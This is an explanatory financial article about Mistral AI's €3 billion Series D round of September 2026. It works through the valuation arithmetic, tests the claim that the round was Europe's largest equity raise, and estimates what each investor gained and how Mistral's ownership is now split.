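# Mistral's €3 billion funding round of September 2026 and its valuation gap with OpenAI and Anthropic

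## What did Mistral raise in September 2026, and what does the valuation mean?

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models (AI systems that produce text and computer code) and sells them mainly to companies and governments. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in Paris in 2023, after working as researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. Mensch is chief executive, Lample chief science officer and Lacroix chief technology officer. Mistral AI lists finance, manufacturing, defence, energy and the public sector as its main fields on its company page. It also sells software for building on its models, computing capacity, and the services of engineers who adapt the models to a customer's systems. It has more than 125 large customers, including Airbus, the bank HSBC and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

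On 8 September 2026 Mistral announced its Series D, its fifth main funding round, in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The company says it raised €3 billion at a post-money valuation of "more than €21 billion", and calls the round the largest equity fundraising ever completed by a European technology company. Samsung Electronics of South Korea led the round. The co-leads were the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up and the investment firm EQT manages, and PSG Equity, an investment firm that already held Mistral shares. In June, *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) had relayed a Bloomberg report of talks to raise about €3 billion at a slightly lower valuation of roughly €20 billion.

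Mistral said that the money would expand its frontier research (work on models among the most capable in the world), add computing capacity for training, and pay for infrastructure and growth abroad. It did not say how much would go to each. Its chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, also put models and frontier research first when he spoke to Reuters (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) gives the most concrete list: new chips for training, new data centres to host more customers, and sales staff for markets such as India and the United States.

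### Equity, valuation, recurring revenue and open weights

A company can raise money by selling equity or by borrowing. In an equity round, investors buy new shares and become part owners. They share in the company's gains and losses, and the company does not have to repay them. Lenders get no ownership, but the company owes them repayment with interest however the business does. Announcements sometimes add the two together. Mistral's Series B of June 2024 is usually given as €600 million, but Coverager's *Mistral AI raises €600 million* splits that into €468 million of equity and €132 million of debt.

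The post-money valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by all the company's shares, including the new ones. Subtracting the new cash gives the pre-money valuation, which is what the investors' price implies for the business as it stood before they paid:

pre-money valuation = post-money valuation − new cash

share of the company sold = new cash ÷ post-money valuation

Neither valuation is money that the company has received. Mistral took in €3 billion in September 2026, not €21 billion.

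Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is current subscription and contract income scaled up to a full year. A company that earns €50 million from subscriptions in December has an ARR of €600 million, even if it earned only €300 million over the whole year because its income was lower in earlier months. Bergqvist told Reuters that Mistral was on track for $1 billion of ARR by the end of 2026. That figure refers to the company's expected pace in December, not its total sales for the year.

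A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output. The developer of an open-weight model lets others download the weights, under a licence that may restrict their use. In *Mistral AI, Europe's full-stack AI champion*, the Scaleup Europe Fund's managers Lepke, Braun and colleagues write that this lets customers run the model on their own infrastructure and adjust it with their own data. With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's service, or to a cloud company that hosts the model, and never hold the weights.

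### Mistral's rounds from 2023 to 2026

| Round | Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | June 2023 | €105 million | €240 million (basis not stated) | Lightspeed |
| Series A | December 2023 | €385 million | €2 billion post-money | Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) |
| Series B | June 2024 | €600 million, of which €468 million equity | €5.8 billion post-money | General Catalyst and DST Global |
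| Series C | September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion post-money | ASML |
| Series D | September 2026 | €3 billion | more than €21 billion post-money (reported as €21.3 billion) | Samsung Electronics, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity |

The amounts and dates match the list that Orrick (2026), Mistral's law firm since its founding, published with the Series D. The lead investors and valuations come mostly from parties to the deals. Lightspeed, an American venture capital firm, announced the seed round in *Building With Mistral* (2023), and the €240 million valuation comes from Tech.eu's *FantAstIque! French start-up Mistral AI raises a €105 million Seed round* (2023). The figures for the next two rounds come from Latham & Watkins, a law firm on the investors' side, in *Latham Advises General Catalyst on Mistral AI’s €385 Million Series A Funding* (2023) and *Latham Advises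 General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI’s €595 Million Series* (2024). Mistral's terms for the Series C are in *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025), which the French state investor Caisse des Dépôts published because its subsidiary Bpifrance took part.

Some of these figures vary between sources, but not by enough to matter here. Latham & Watkins puts the Series B at €595 million, while Orrick puts it at €600 million. For the Series A, École Polytechnique's *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023) gives $385 million at a valuation of nearly $2 billion. The table uses the same numbers in euros, following the law firms. Mistral has also raised at least one small sum outside the lettered rounds. Invezz's *Mistral AI secures €1.7 billion as ASML becomes top backer* (2025) lists a convertible investment of $16.3 million, which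 turns into shares at a later date.

### How much did the valuation rise?

Mistral itself said only "more than €21 billion". The more exact figure of €21.3 billion comes from Journal du Net, in a report that credits the radio station France Inter and Mensch. With it the calculation runs as follows:

- share sold: 3.0 ÷ 21.3 = 14.1%
- pre-money valuation: 21.3 − 3.0 = €18.3 billion
- increase over the Series C: 18.3 ÷ 11.7 = 1.56, or 56%

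Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026) and The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026) both reported a much larger jump, with the valuation nearly doubling. That compares the post-money valuations of €11.7 billion and €21.3 billion, a rise of 82%. The comparison fairly describes the change in the company's size, but €3 billion of the €9.6 billion difference is cash that the new investors had just paid in. Only the remaining €6.6 billion is a higher price for what Mistral already was. Shares bought in September 2025 and held therefore rose 56% on paper, or 54% if the true valuation was exactly €21 billion.

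By the same method, the Series B valued the existing business at about €5.3 billion before the new equity, 167% more than the Series A had six months earlier. The Series C valued it at €10 billion, up 72% in fifteen months, or about 55% a year. The latest round's 56% increase continues that pace, although it is the largest increase so far in euros.

The 56% figure depends on two assumptions, and Mistral has published nothing that would confirm either. One is that all €3 billion bought new shares. Investors in a late round often also buy existing shares from founders, employees or early backers, and that money goes to the sellers rather than the company. Orrick's *European Venture Capital Deal Term Review 2025–26* (2026), which covers more than 400 deals the firm handled in 2025, found such sales in 21% of equity financings and more than a third of Series C rounds. If, say, €500 million of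 the Series D had gone to sellers of existing shares, the pre-money valuation would be €18.8 billion and the rise 61%.

The other assumption is that Mistral issued no other shares between the two rounds or as part of the second. Growing companies usually do, mainly as employee options. Orrick found that 65% of the financings enlarged the pool of shares set aside for options, and that in 82% of those cases the existing shareholders bore all the dilution, because the deal counted the enlarged pool in the pre-money valuation. If new options made up 5% of Mistral after the round, they would account for about €1.1 billion of the €18.3 billion, leaving €17.2 billion for the shares that existed in September 2025, a rise of 47%. The two corrections have opposite effects, and neither brings the increase close to a doubling.

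The one outside check on the method comes from the Series C, for which ASML published both its investment and its stake. ASML (2025) paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. Dividing €1.3 billion by the post-money valuation of €11.7 billion gives 11.1%, so the valuation of that round also counted promised shares. No investor has published both figures for the Series D.

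At the exchange rate Reuters used on the day of the announcement ($1 = €0.8603), the €3 billion round comes to about $3.5 billion and the announced valuation of €21 billion to about $24.4 billion. A valuation of €21.3 billion would be $24.8 billion, little more than 1% higher.

### Why the price of a private round is not a market price

The €21 billion valuation is a price negotiated on one date between Mistral and a small group of investors who wanted to buy. Investors who thought it too high stayed out, so the figure doesn't reflect their view. A listed company's share price does reflect such views, because it comes from continuous trading among many people, including those who sell because they think the shares are overpriced. The price in a private round may also cover more than shares. ASML's 2025 investment came with a long-term agreement to use Mistral's models in its own products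 and research, and some of what it paid may reflect the value of that agreement. A stock market listing would give Mistral a price set by open trading, but Bergqvist told Reuters that the company was not in discussions about one.

A more technical problem is that the post-money valuation multiplies the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, even though the shares in most venture-backed companies are not all alike. Late investors usually get preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. The most common of these rights is the liquidation preference. In its standard form ("1x non-participating"), when the company is sold or wound up, the investor can either take back the amount invested before ordinary shareholders are paid or convert to ordinary shares and take a proportional part of the proceeds.

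Suppose only the Series D investors hold this right, and a buyer later acquires Mistral for €10 billion. As ordinary shareholders, they would receive €1.4 billion for their 14.1% stake. With the preference, they would take back their €3 billion instead, leaving €7 billion for everyone else rather than €8.6 billion. They would gain by converting to ordinary shares only if the sale price exceeded €21.3 billion, the post-money valuation. Investors with this protection can agree to pay more per share than they would for ordinary shares, and the headline valuation then applies that higher price to every share in the company.

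In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) measured how much this can matter. They read the terms of each class of share in the legal filings of 135 American "unicorns" (private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion) and valued each class separately. The reported post-money valuations were on average 48% above the fair value they calculated, and 14 of the companies were overvalued by more than 100%. Much of the excess came from strong investor protections. In the working-paper version, they found that 14% of the companies had guaranteed recent investors a minimum return in a stock market listing, 24% had given them a veto over listing at a lower price, and 32% had ranked them ahead of all other investors. Almost half of the 135 companies fell below $1 billion after adjustment for such terms.

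The 48% figure can't be applied directly to Mistral, because it is an average over American companies with very different contracts, and recent European terms look milder. In Orrick's 2025 deals, the plain 1x preference appeared in 77% of financings and in all of those at Series D or later, though Orrick warns that this later group was small. Investors in that group had no anti-dilution protection, which compensates earlier investors if the company later sells shares at a lower price. A plain preference still lifts the reported valuation above the fair value of the whole company, but by less than a guaranteed return would, and by very little if investors think a sale below the price they paid is unlikely.

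Neither Mistral nor the investors and law firms that announced the round disclosed which of these rights the Series D investors hold. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025) describes the French practice of writing liquidation preferences and vetoes into a shareholders' agreement that the founders and main investors sign. Because these terms are undisclosed, the €21.3 billion is best read as the price per share that a few well-informed buyers accepted for the newest shares, multiplied by the total number of shares. The whole company could sell for less, but the published figures are not enough to calculate how much less.

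## Was it the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company?

On 8 September 2026, Mistral's €3 billion round was the largest known by a European technology company without a stock market listing. The London company Isomorphic Labs passed it ten weeks later by raising $5 billion. If listed companies count too, Mistral never held the record, because the Swedish telecoms equipment maker Ericsson raised about €3.3 billion by selling new shares in 2002. The undisclosed rights attached to Mistral's shares hardly affect this comparison, which is based on the amount raised rather than the €21 billion valuation.

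### How Mistral and the press worded the claim

Mistral AI describes the Series D as "the largest equity fundraising round ever completed by a European technology company", without limiting the claim to unlisted companies. Landauro and Howcroft, reporting for Reuters, attributed a narrower claim to Mistral, that it was the biggest equity round by a "privately owned" European technology firm. The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026) also limits the claim to "privately held" companies. The Next Web used both versions in one article, calling it Europe's "largest tech equity round" in the headline and its "biggest private technology round" in the text.

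"Privately owned" has to mean "not listed" here, because the other sense, "not owned by the state", would include most listed companies and hardly narrow the claim. Mistral may have meant only unlisted companies, since start-up investors usually use "round" only for a share sale that an unlisted company negotiates with chosen investors. A general reader has no reason to know that and would take the sentence to cover every European technology company.

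Calling the deal Europe's largest venture capital round would narrow the claim again. Venture capital usually means investment in young, fast-growing companies by specialist funds. Strictly, the term excludes large placements with pension funds and industrial companies, including the deal that came closest to Mistral's before September 2026.

### Earlier rounds by unlisted companies

That deal was the $2.75 billion round that Northvolt, a Swedish battery cell maker, raised in June 2021. The announcement, OMERS's *Northvolt raises $2.75 billion in equity to deploy further battery cell capacity* (2021), describes a private placement led by four Swedish state pension funds, the Canadian pension fund OMERS, Goldman Sachs Asset Management and Volkswagen. The round was all equity, and the money went to Northvolt for factories and research. The announcement also gives a figure of more than $6.5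 billion, which is the total Northvolt had raised by then, including loans.

InsideEVs' *Northvolt Raises $2.75 Billion More And Expands Targets* puts Volkswagen's $620 million contribution to the round at about €500 million. At that exchange rate, Northvolt's whole round was worth roughly €2.2 billion, so Mistral's was about 35% larger in euros. In dollars it was 27% larger, because the euro was worth less in September 2026 than in June 2021.

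Other recent rounds in AI, data centres and defence were smaller still. BeBeez's *Record breakers Europe's top 10 AI funding rounds of 2025* (2025) ranks Mistral's €1.7 billion Series C first and the €958 million raised by Nscale, a London company that builds AI data centres, second. The German defence company Helsing raised €600 million in June 2025. In May 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026), which uses AI to design medicines, announced a Series B of $2.1 billion, or about €1.8 billion at the September exchange rate.

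Financial technology is harder to check because the British finance app Revolut has not always published the size of its share sales. In November 2025 Revolut (2025) completed a sale at a valuation of $75 billion. It called the deal a fundraise but also said that it provided "liquidity for employees", meaning that staff could sell shares they already owned. According to The Block's *Revolut reaches $75 billion valuation following completion of latest share sale*, Revolut did not disclose the size, and Bloomberg had reported a month earlier that the company was exploring a sale of about $3 billion (about €2.6 billion) in new and existing shares combined. Even a sale of that full amount would have been smaller than Mistral's round, and only part of the money would have gone to Revolut.

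Revolut's next sale, in July 2026, consisted of existing shares, so none of the money went to the company. Roof reported in *Revolut Targets at Least $750 Million Share Sale Amid Strong Demand* that Revolut was targeting at least $750 million and had enough interest for $2 billion, depending on how many employees and early shareholders wanted to sell. Revolut's last sizeable round with a published amount was the $800 million Series E of 2021.

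### Share sales by listed companies

Ericsson's rights issue of 2002 is the clearest counterexample to Mistral's own wording. In a rights issue, a listed company offers new shares to existing shareholders in proportion to their holdings, usually at a discount. Ericsson was short of cash after telecoms spending collapsed, and it raised about 30 billion Swedish kronor this way, or some €3.3 billion at the time. The deal involved no borrowing. Ericsson raised only about a tenth more than Mistral, and the difference is slightly smaller after the costs of the issue.

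Two stock market listings were larger, but they raised much less money for the companies themselves. When the German chipmaker Infineon listed in March 2000, investors paid about €6 billion for its shares. Most of that went to its parent company, Siemens, and only around a tenth went to Infineon for new shares. When the British chip designer Arm listed in New York in September 2023, all of the roughly $4.9 billion went to its Japanese owner, SoftBank, which sold the shares.

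| Share sale | Amount | In euros at the time | Who received the money | Debt in the sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unlisted companies** | | | | |
| Isomorphic Labs, Series C, November 2026 | $5 billion | about €4.3 billion (September 2026 rate) | the company | none stated |
| Mistral, Series D, September 2026 | €3 billion | €3 billion | the company (any sale of existing shares is undisclosed) | no |
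| Northvolt, private placement, June 2021 | $2.75 billion | about €2.2 billion | the company | no |
| Revolut, share sale, November 2025 | undisclosed; about $3 billion under discussion | about €2.6 billion, if completed in full | employees, and possibly the company | none stated |
| Isomorphic Labs, Series B, May 2026 | $2.1 billion | about €1.8 billion (September 2026 rate) | the company | none stated |
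| Revolut, share sale, July 2026 | $750 million to $2 billion planned | about €0.6–1.7 billion | employees and early shareholders | no |
| Nscale, Series B, September 2025 | €958 million | €958 million | the company | none stated |
| Helsing, June 2025 | €600 million | €600 million | the company | none stated |
| **Listed companies and listings** | | | | |
| Infineon, listing, March 2000 | about €6 billion | about €6 billion | mostly Siemens | no |
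| Arm, listing, September 2023 | about $4.9 billion | about €4.5 billion | SoftBank | no |
| Ericsson, rights issue, 2002 | about SEK 30 billion | about €3.3 billion | the company | no |

### How the answer changes with the definition

Which deal in the table is the largest depends on what counts as an "equity round". If the term covers any sale of shares in a European technology company, Infineon's listing is well ahead. If the company has to receive the money, Infineon and Arm drop out and Ericsson comes first. Mistral comes first on 8 September 2026 only if listed companies are left out altogether. That restriction is reasonable, because a listed company can offer shares to its existing owners and to the whole market, whereas Mistral had to find a few investors willing to hold shares that they can't easily sell. But the claim should include the restriction, as the Reuters version does.

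The definition of a technology company matters more for listed companies than for unlisted ones. Some people would class Northvolt, which was unlisted, as a manufacturer, but Mistral's round was larger than Northvolt's anyway. If telecoms operators count, Mistral's round was not the largest, because France Télécom raised about €15 billion, five times as much, in its 2003 rights issue. If only software and AI companies count, Ericsson, Infineon and Arm are excluded, and none of the remaining older deals in the table was larger than Mistral's.

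Adjusting for inflation makes the older deals larger relative to Mistral's. Euro-area consumer prices have risen by a little over a fifth since mid-2021, so Northvolt's €2.2 billion is worth about €2.7 billion in 2026 money, still less than Mistral's €3 billion. In dollars, Mistral's lead over Northvolt was only 27% before adjustment, and it nearly disappears because American prices have also risen by more than a fifth. Ericsson's €3.3 billion, already more than Mistral raised, is worth more than €5 billion today because euro-area prices have risen by more than 60% since 2002.

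### The larger round of November 2026

On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $5 billion Series C led by the American investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also invested, and the new investors included Andreessen Horowitz, which owns shares in Mistral. The company says it will use the money to improve its models of biology and take its drug candidates into clinical trials. At the exchange rate of 8 September, the round is worth about €4.3 billion, 43% more than Mistral raised. The euro would have to be worth $1.67 for $5 billion to equal Mistral's €3 billion, and it has never been worth that much.

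Isomorphic is a European company in the ordinary sense because it has its headquarters in London, just as Arm was British while SoftBank owned it. Its American parent is therefore a weak reason to leave the record with Mistral. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) introduces it as "Alphabet Inc.'s Isomorphic Labs" and traces it to Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, from which it emerged in 2021. Mistral has many American shareholders but no American parent, and that difference is important to readers interested in whether Europe can finance companies that it also controls.

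The other possible objection is that Isomorphic belongs to the drug industry. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round* (Taylor, 2026), written for a biotechnology publication, calls it an "AI drug development startup". But Isomorphic describes itself as an AI company, and its main asset is a set of AI models. *European tech funding nearly doubles to €11.9B in November* (2026), from the trade publication Tech.eu, also counts it as a technology company and names its round as the main reason for the month's increase. Excluding Isomorphic would require a narrower definition of technology than Mistral's claim suggests.

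Another round of this size is unlikely to have closed in October. Tech.eu's *October 2026's top 10 European tech deals you need to know about* (2026) describes a sharp fall in funding with a fairly stable number of deals. November's total of €11.9 billion was nearly double October's, so October's must have been a little over €6 billion. A €3 billion round would have made up about half of that.

### How large the round is within French and European funding

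According to The French Tech Journal, Mistral's round took French start-up funding for 2026 past €8 billion, compared with €7.8 billion in all of 2025. The round accounts for about 37% of the money French start-ups had raised by early September, and nearly equals the €3.1 billion they raised in all of 2017.

The rest of French tech raised just over €5 billion in a little more than eight months of 2026, a pace of about €7.3 billion a year. In 2025 it raised €6.1 billion, excluding Mistral's Series C. So French funding was growing by about a fifth even without Mistral. A few large rounds can move that growth figure in either direction, and the last four months of 2026 may change it.

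Over shorter periods Mistral's share is much higher. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D, 100 days to save EU Inc* (2026) counted more than 70 European deals worth over €3.9 billion in the week of the announcement, about three quarters of it Mistral's. For the 30 days up to 8 September, Tech.eu's *Mistral AI closes €3B round* (2026), an AI-written summary of the publication's deal database, gives these shares:

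- 91.5% of the €3.28 billion that French companies raised, in seven deals
- 80.9% of the €3.71 billion that went to AI companies across Europe
- 31.2% of all European technology funding, which came to €9.6 billion in 162 deals

The same figures show why it matters to separate debt from equity. The United Kingdom ranked first that month with €4.0 billion and France second, but €2.7 billion of the British total was debt. The remaining €1.3 billion was less than half of what Mistral raised alone.

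Very large rounds can also give a misleading picture of the whole market. Isomorphic's €4.3 billion was about 36% of the European total for November 2026. Without it, the month's total was €7.6 billion, close to the €7.8 billion and €7.5 billion that Tech.eu recorded for February and March. The number of deals fell in November even though the total nearly doubled. Mistral's round likewise reflects investors' interest in Mistral and is a poor guide to how easily an ordinary European start-up could raise money that autumn.

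### What "second-highest-valued private tech group" means

Bergqvist, Mistral's finance chief, told Landauro and Howcroft that the round made Mistral Europe's "second-highest-valued private tech group". This claim is separate from the record because it ranks companies by valuation, not by money raised. "Private" again means unlisted, so the ranking leaves out companies such as ASML and the German software company SAP, which are each worth many times as much as Mistral.

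Revolut almost certainly ranks first by valuation. Reuters' *Revolut starts share sale at $115 billion valuation, source says* gives the price of Revolut's July 2026 sale as $2,017 a share. At $115 billion, or about €99 billion, Revolut was worth 4.7 times as much as Mistral, which ranked second. Revolut's valuation is based on the price at which employees and early investors could sell existing shares, while Mistral's is based on the price new investors paid in a fundraising round.

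Mistral may also have lost second place in November. Its announced valuation of €21 billion was worth about $24.4 billion on the day of the announcement, and Isomorphic's $5 billion Series C is about a fifth of that. Isomorphic is therefore more valuable than Mistral unless its Series C investors received more than about a fifth of the company. Investors in Mistral's round received about 14%.

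## Who invested, and what does each investor gain?

Twenty-three investors bought that 14%. Mistral AI named them all but did not publish how much each paid. Four are technology companies or their investment arms: the American chip designer Nvidia, Samsung Electronics, ASML, and Salesforce Ventures, which belongs to the software company Salesforce. Four more are wholly or partly public: the Scaleup Europe Fund, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, Bpifrance, and Belfius, a Belgian bank that the state took over in 2011. The other 15 are financial investors, mostly venture capital firms, private equity firms and asset managers. At least nine of the 23 are American.

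Financial investors gain only if Mistral's shares rise in value. Samsung and ASML also use Mistral's models, Nvidia sells chips to Mistral, and public investors want Europe to have a large AI company. These extra benefits make it harder to tell how much of the €21 billion valuation reflects Mistral's prospects as a business.

### Samsung

The day after the round, Samsung (2026) announced a partnership under which its chip division will use Mistral's products, including the language model Mistral Large, to build AI models adapted to its own data. Samsung wants to use these models to detect defects, tune equipment and stabilise yield, the proportion of chips that work. *Samsung Leads 4.7 Trillion Won Investment in French AI Firm Mistral* (Han, 2026) reports that Samsung will introduce the models in phases and later extend them across its memory, logic and contract manufacturing businesses.

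The models will run on Samsung's own machines. *삼성전자, 미스트랄 4.7조 투자 주도…'AI 동맹' 확대* (박, 2026) explains that South Korean law protects many of the division's designs and processes as "national core technology", so Samsung can't easily send design or yield data to an outside AI service. That gives Samsung a practical reason to choose Mistral over a more capable closed model. Samsung could also run other open-weight models in its own data centres, but Mistral will provide engineers to adapt its models to chipmaking.

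Samsung called its investment a "strategic equity stake" but did not disclose the amount, as MLex's *Samsung invests in Mistral AI, adopts its AI systems for chipmaking* (2026) also notes. In July, Reuters' *Samsung in talks to invest in Mistral at 20 billion euro valuation* put the planned investment at "hundreds of millions of euros", while foreign reports cited in 권 (2026), *삼성, ‘유럽의 오픈AI’에 베팅…미스트랄 4.7조 투자판 주도*, put it at up to €1 billion. At a valuation of €21.3 billion, €300 million would buy 1.4% of Mistral and €1 billion would buy 4.7%.

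Samsung's venture capital arm joined Mistral's Series B in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'European OpenAI' Raises 900 Billion Won... Samsung and Nvidia Also Invest*. Landauro and Howcroft's description of Samsung as a first-time investor is therefore true of Samsung Electronics, but not of the whole group.

Samsung also makes memory chips, and Mistral could become a customer. 박 reports that Samsung became a memory partner in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project in October 2025 and invested in Anthropic's Series H in May 2026. Samsung is building ties with several AI developers whose data centres will need its chips, rather than choosing Mistral over its American rivals.

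Samsung and Mistral have discussed memory but not announced a supply deal. Mensch met the head of Samsung's chip division in April 2026, when Mistral was looking for a stable supply of semiconductors, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung, Mistral AI discuss cooperation in AI memory sector* (2026). Samsung's September announcement covers only its use of Mistral's AI in its own operations.

A guaranteed supply of memory would be valuable in 2026. *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026) reports from Samsung's quarterly filing that the company's average memory price in the first nine months of the year was about 270% above the 2025 average, and that its memory lines ran at full capacity. But the fastest memory in an AI data centre is built into the processors, so Nvidia, not Mistral, buys it. A direct deal with Samsung would mainly help Mistral get ordinary server memory and storage.

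### ASML

ASML supplied €1.3 billion (76%) of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in its 2025 Series C. That investment made ASML Mistral's main shareholder, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Mistral AI raises €1.7bil as ASML becomes its top shareholder* (2025). Samsung's reported €1 billion would be at most a third of the Series D.

ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon and run on large amounts of software. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, says in the company's *Annual Report 2025* that ASML needed outside partners to get the benefits of AI for itself and its customers. It began looking for partners, including Mistral, when generative AI appeared. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the agreement with Mistral went "beyond a traditional vendor-client relationship" and would also make Mistral more valuable. As a large shareholder,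 ASML would share in that gain.

There is little published evidence of results. In *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*, Dassen writes that Mistral's model helps ASML write software, and credits it with "a pivotal role" in developing the company's machines. Coding help matters to a company with so much software, but companies can buy it by subscription without owning shares in the supplier. Dassen is also not neutral, because he represents ASML on Mistral's Strategic Committee. The agreement's larger aims, better machines for chipmakers and joint research, would probably take more than a year to show results.

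At the Series D price, the stake ASML bought for €1.3 billion is worth about €2.0 billion. ASML invested again in September 2026 but did not say how much. Keeping its 11% stake would have cost about €330 million. If it bought very little, its stake fell to around 9.5%. Samsung would have needed to buy two thirds of the round to overtake it, so ASML almost certainly still owns more of Mistral than Samsung does.

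### Public money and the Scaleup Europe Fund

The Next Web reports that the European Commission set up the Scaleup Europe Fund, worth roughly €5 billion, so that the continent's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. Europe has many funds that can invest a few million euros in a young company, but few that can put several hundred million into an older one. American investors have often led those later rounds.

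The Commission contributes to the fund but designed it to raise most of its money from private institutions. The first investors it named, in late 2025, included Novo Holdings of Denmark, CriteriaCaixa of Spain and the Dutch pension manager APG. EQT, a Swedish investment firm, won the job of managing the fund in May 2026, less than four months before the Mistral round.

Neither Mistral nor EQT announced how much the fund invested. Large investment funds commonly put no more than 10% to 20% of their capital into any one company. If EQT's fund follows a similar limit, it could have invested at most €500 million to €1 billion in Mistral, or 17% to 33% of the round. Most of the fund's money is private, so taxpayers would have supplied less than half of that sum.

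Using a private manager should protect the fund against overpaying for political reasons, since such managers usually earn a share of the profits. But a fund with a mandate to support large European technology companies has few AI developers to choose from, so EQT would have found it hard to explain staying out of Mistral's round.

Even with the fund, Mistral still had to raise money abroad. A South Korean company led the round, and at least nine American investors joined. European public money made the round larger or easier to fill.

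Three other investors have links to governments. Luxembourg invested for the first time, directly as a state. Bpifrance, which finances French companies, was already a shareholder before the Series C, according to the list from Caisse des Dépôts. Belfius is also a customer, and Fortune (2025) named it among the prominent clients Mistral had won by January 2025. The amounts these three invested are unpublished, so the public share of the €3 billion can't be calculated.

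### Nvidia as shareholder and supplier

Nvidia has owned shares in Mistral since at least the 2024 Series B and supplies the processors for Mistral Compute, Mistral's European computing platform, according to BusinessGhana's *What is Mistral AI*. Some of the money Mistral raises therefore goes to Nvidia.

Suppose Nvidia invested €100 million in the Series D and Mistral spent €1 billion of the proceeds on Nvidia chips. At a gross margin of about 70%, close to what Nvidia has reported in recent years, Nvidia would make a gross profit of about €700 million. It could lose its whole investment and still gain overall, provided that Mistral would not have bought the chips without that investment.

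That condition probably doesn't hold here, because Nvidia is one of 23 investors and Mistral would very likely have raised most of the money and bought many of the same chips anyway. A more plausible benefit for Nvidia is a wider choice of customers. Google and Amazon, two of the largest buyers of AI chips, also design their own, so Nvidia gains if smaller companies such as Mistral can afford large data centres. How far Mistral depends on Nvidia also affects its claim to sovereignty.

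### The financial investors

PSG Equity, an American firm that invests in growing software companies, was the only financial investor among the three leaders of the round. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, and Advent, a private equity firm, are also American and invested in Mistral for the first time. The announcement refers to "funds and accounts" that BlackRock manages, which means the money belongs to its clients.

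The American venture firms that led Mistral's early rounds, Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and General Catalyst, all invested again. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z* (2026) shows that General Catalyst and a16z each had their own legal team on the deal. Early investors often buy in later rounds to keep their ownership percentage from shrinking. They also benefit from a high price, because venture funds usually value their older shares based on the latest round. A fund that bought at the Series A price can now report those shares at about seven times what it paid.

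Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, an early adviser to Mistral who runs the French health insurer Alan, took credit for bringing in a "large majority" of the backers Mistral had by January 2025, according to Fortune. Mistral found investors through personal networks, as start-ups often do, rather than an open auction, so relatively few investors may have had the chance to bid.

### Who owns and controls Mistral?

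On the day of the announcement, Boero (2026) asked in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?* how far France's "champion" still controls its own capital. Mistral did not publish its shareholders' stakes, but they can be estimated from the terms of its five main funding rounds.

Each round reduces the percentage that earlier shareholders own. The Series A investors, for example, bought 385 ÷ 2,000 = 19.3% of the company. The next three rounds sold 8.1%, 14.5% and 14.1%, so their share today is:

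19.3% × 0.919 × 0.855 × 0.859 = 13.0%

| Shareholders | Paid for shares | Estimated share of Mistral today | Paper value of each €1 invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed investors | €105 million | 17–24% | €34–48 |
| Series A investors | €385 million | 13% | €7.20 |
| Series B investors | €468 million | 6% | €2.70 |
| Series C investors | €1.7 billion | 12%, of which ASML 9.5% | €1.56 |
| Series D investors | €3 billion | 14% | €1.00 |
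| Founders, employees and others | – | 31–38% | – |

Each row counts only the shares that investors bought in that round, so a firm that invested several times appears in several rows. The seed round has a range because it is unclear whether its €240 million valuation included the new cash. The estimate assumes that all the equity money bought new shares and that Mistral issued no others. New employee options would make the last row larger, and share sales by founders or employees would make it smaller.

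The three founders share the last row with employees, so they almost certainly own well under half of Mistral. They could still control it, because Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a French type of company whose shareholders are largely free to decide how votes and powers are distributed. Its statutes can give some shares extra votes or reserve certain decisions for the founders. Mistral did not say in its announcement whether its statutes do either, or who sits on its governing bodies.

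ASML is the only investor that has made a seat at Mistral public. The Decoder's *ASML becomes the largest shareholder in Mistral AI* reported that ASML would join Mistral's board, but ASML itself announced only a seat on the Strategic Committee, with "an advisory role" in strategy and technology decisions. An advisory member can't block a decision, although ASML may have separate veto rights as a shareholder. Samsung did not announce a seat.

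American investors probably own more of Mistral than ASML and Samsung do together. Investors in the first three rounds, which American firms led or co-led, bought shares that now make up 36% to 43% of the company. European investors bought some of those shares, so the American total from those rounds is below 43%. The shares from the last two rounds, which ASML and Samsung led, make up about 27%. The Next Web's contrast between Mistral's support from manufacturers and money from American venture firms therefore fits the last two rounds better than the company as a whole.

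On the published figures, Mistral has grown with a great deal of American money but without an American majority owner. Even a single American firm that had bought every share in the first three rounds would own less than half of Mistral today, and many firms shared those rounds. Whether American shareholders can jointly block a sale or a listing depends on agreements that are not public.

### Industrial demand or a strategic price?

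The French Tech Journal reports that Mensch called Samsung's investment "another validation" of Mistral's usefulness in high-end manufacturing, after ASML's investment a year earlier. The claim has some merit, because both companies know manufacturing well, have confidential data that they want to keep in their own buildings, and have committed to using the models in their own work. A purely financial investor would have had less chance to test whether the models are useful in a chip factory.

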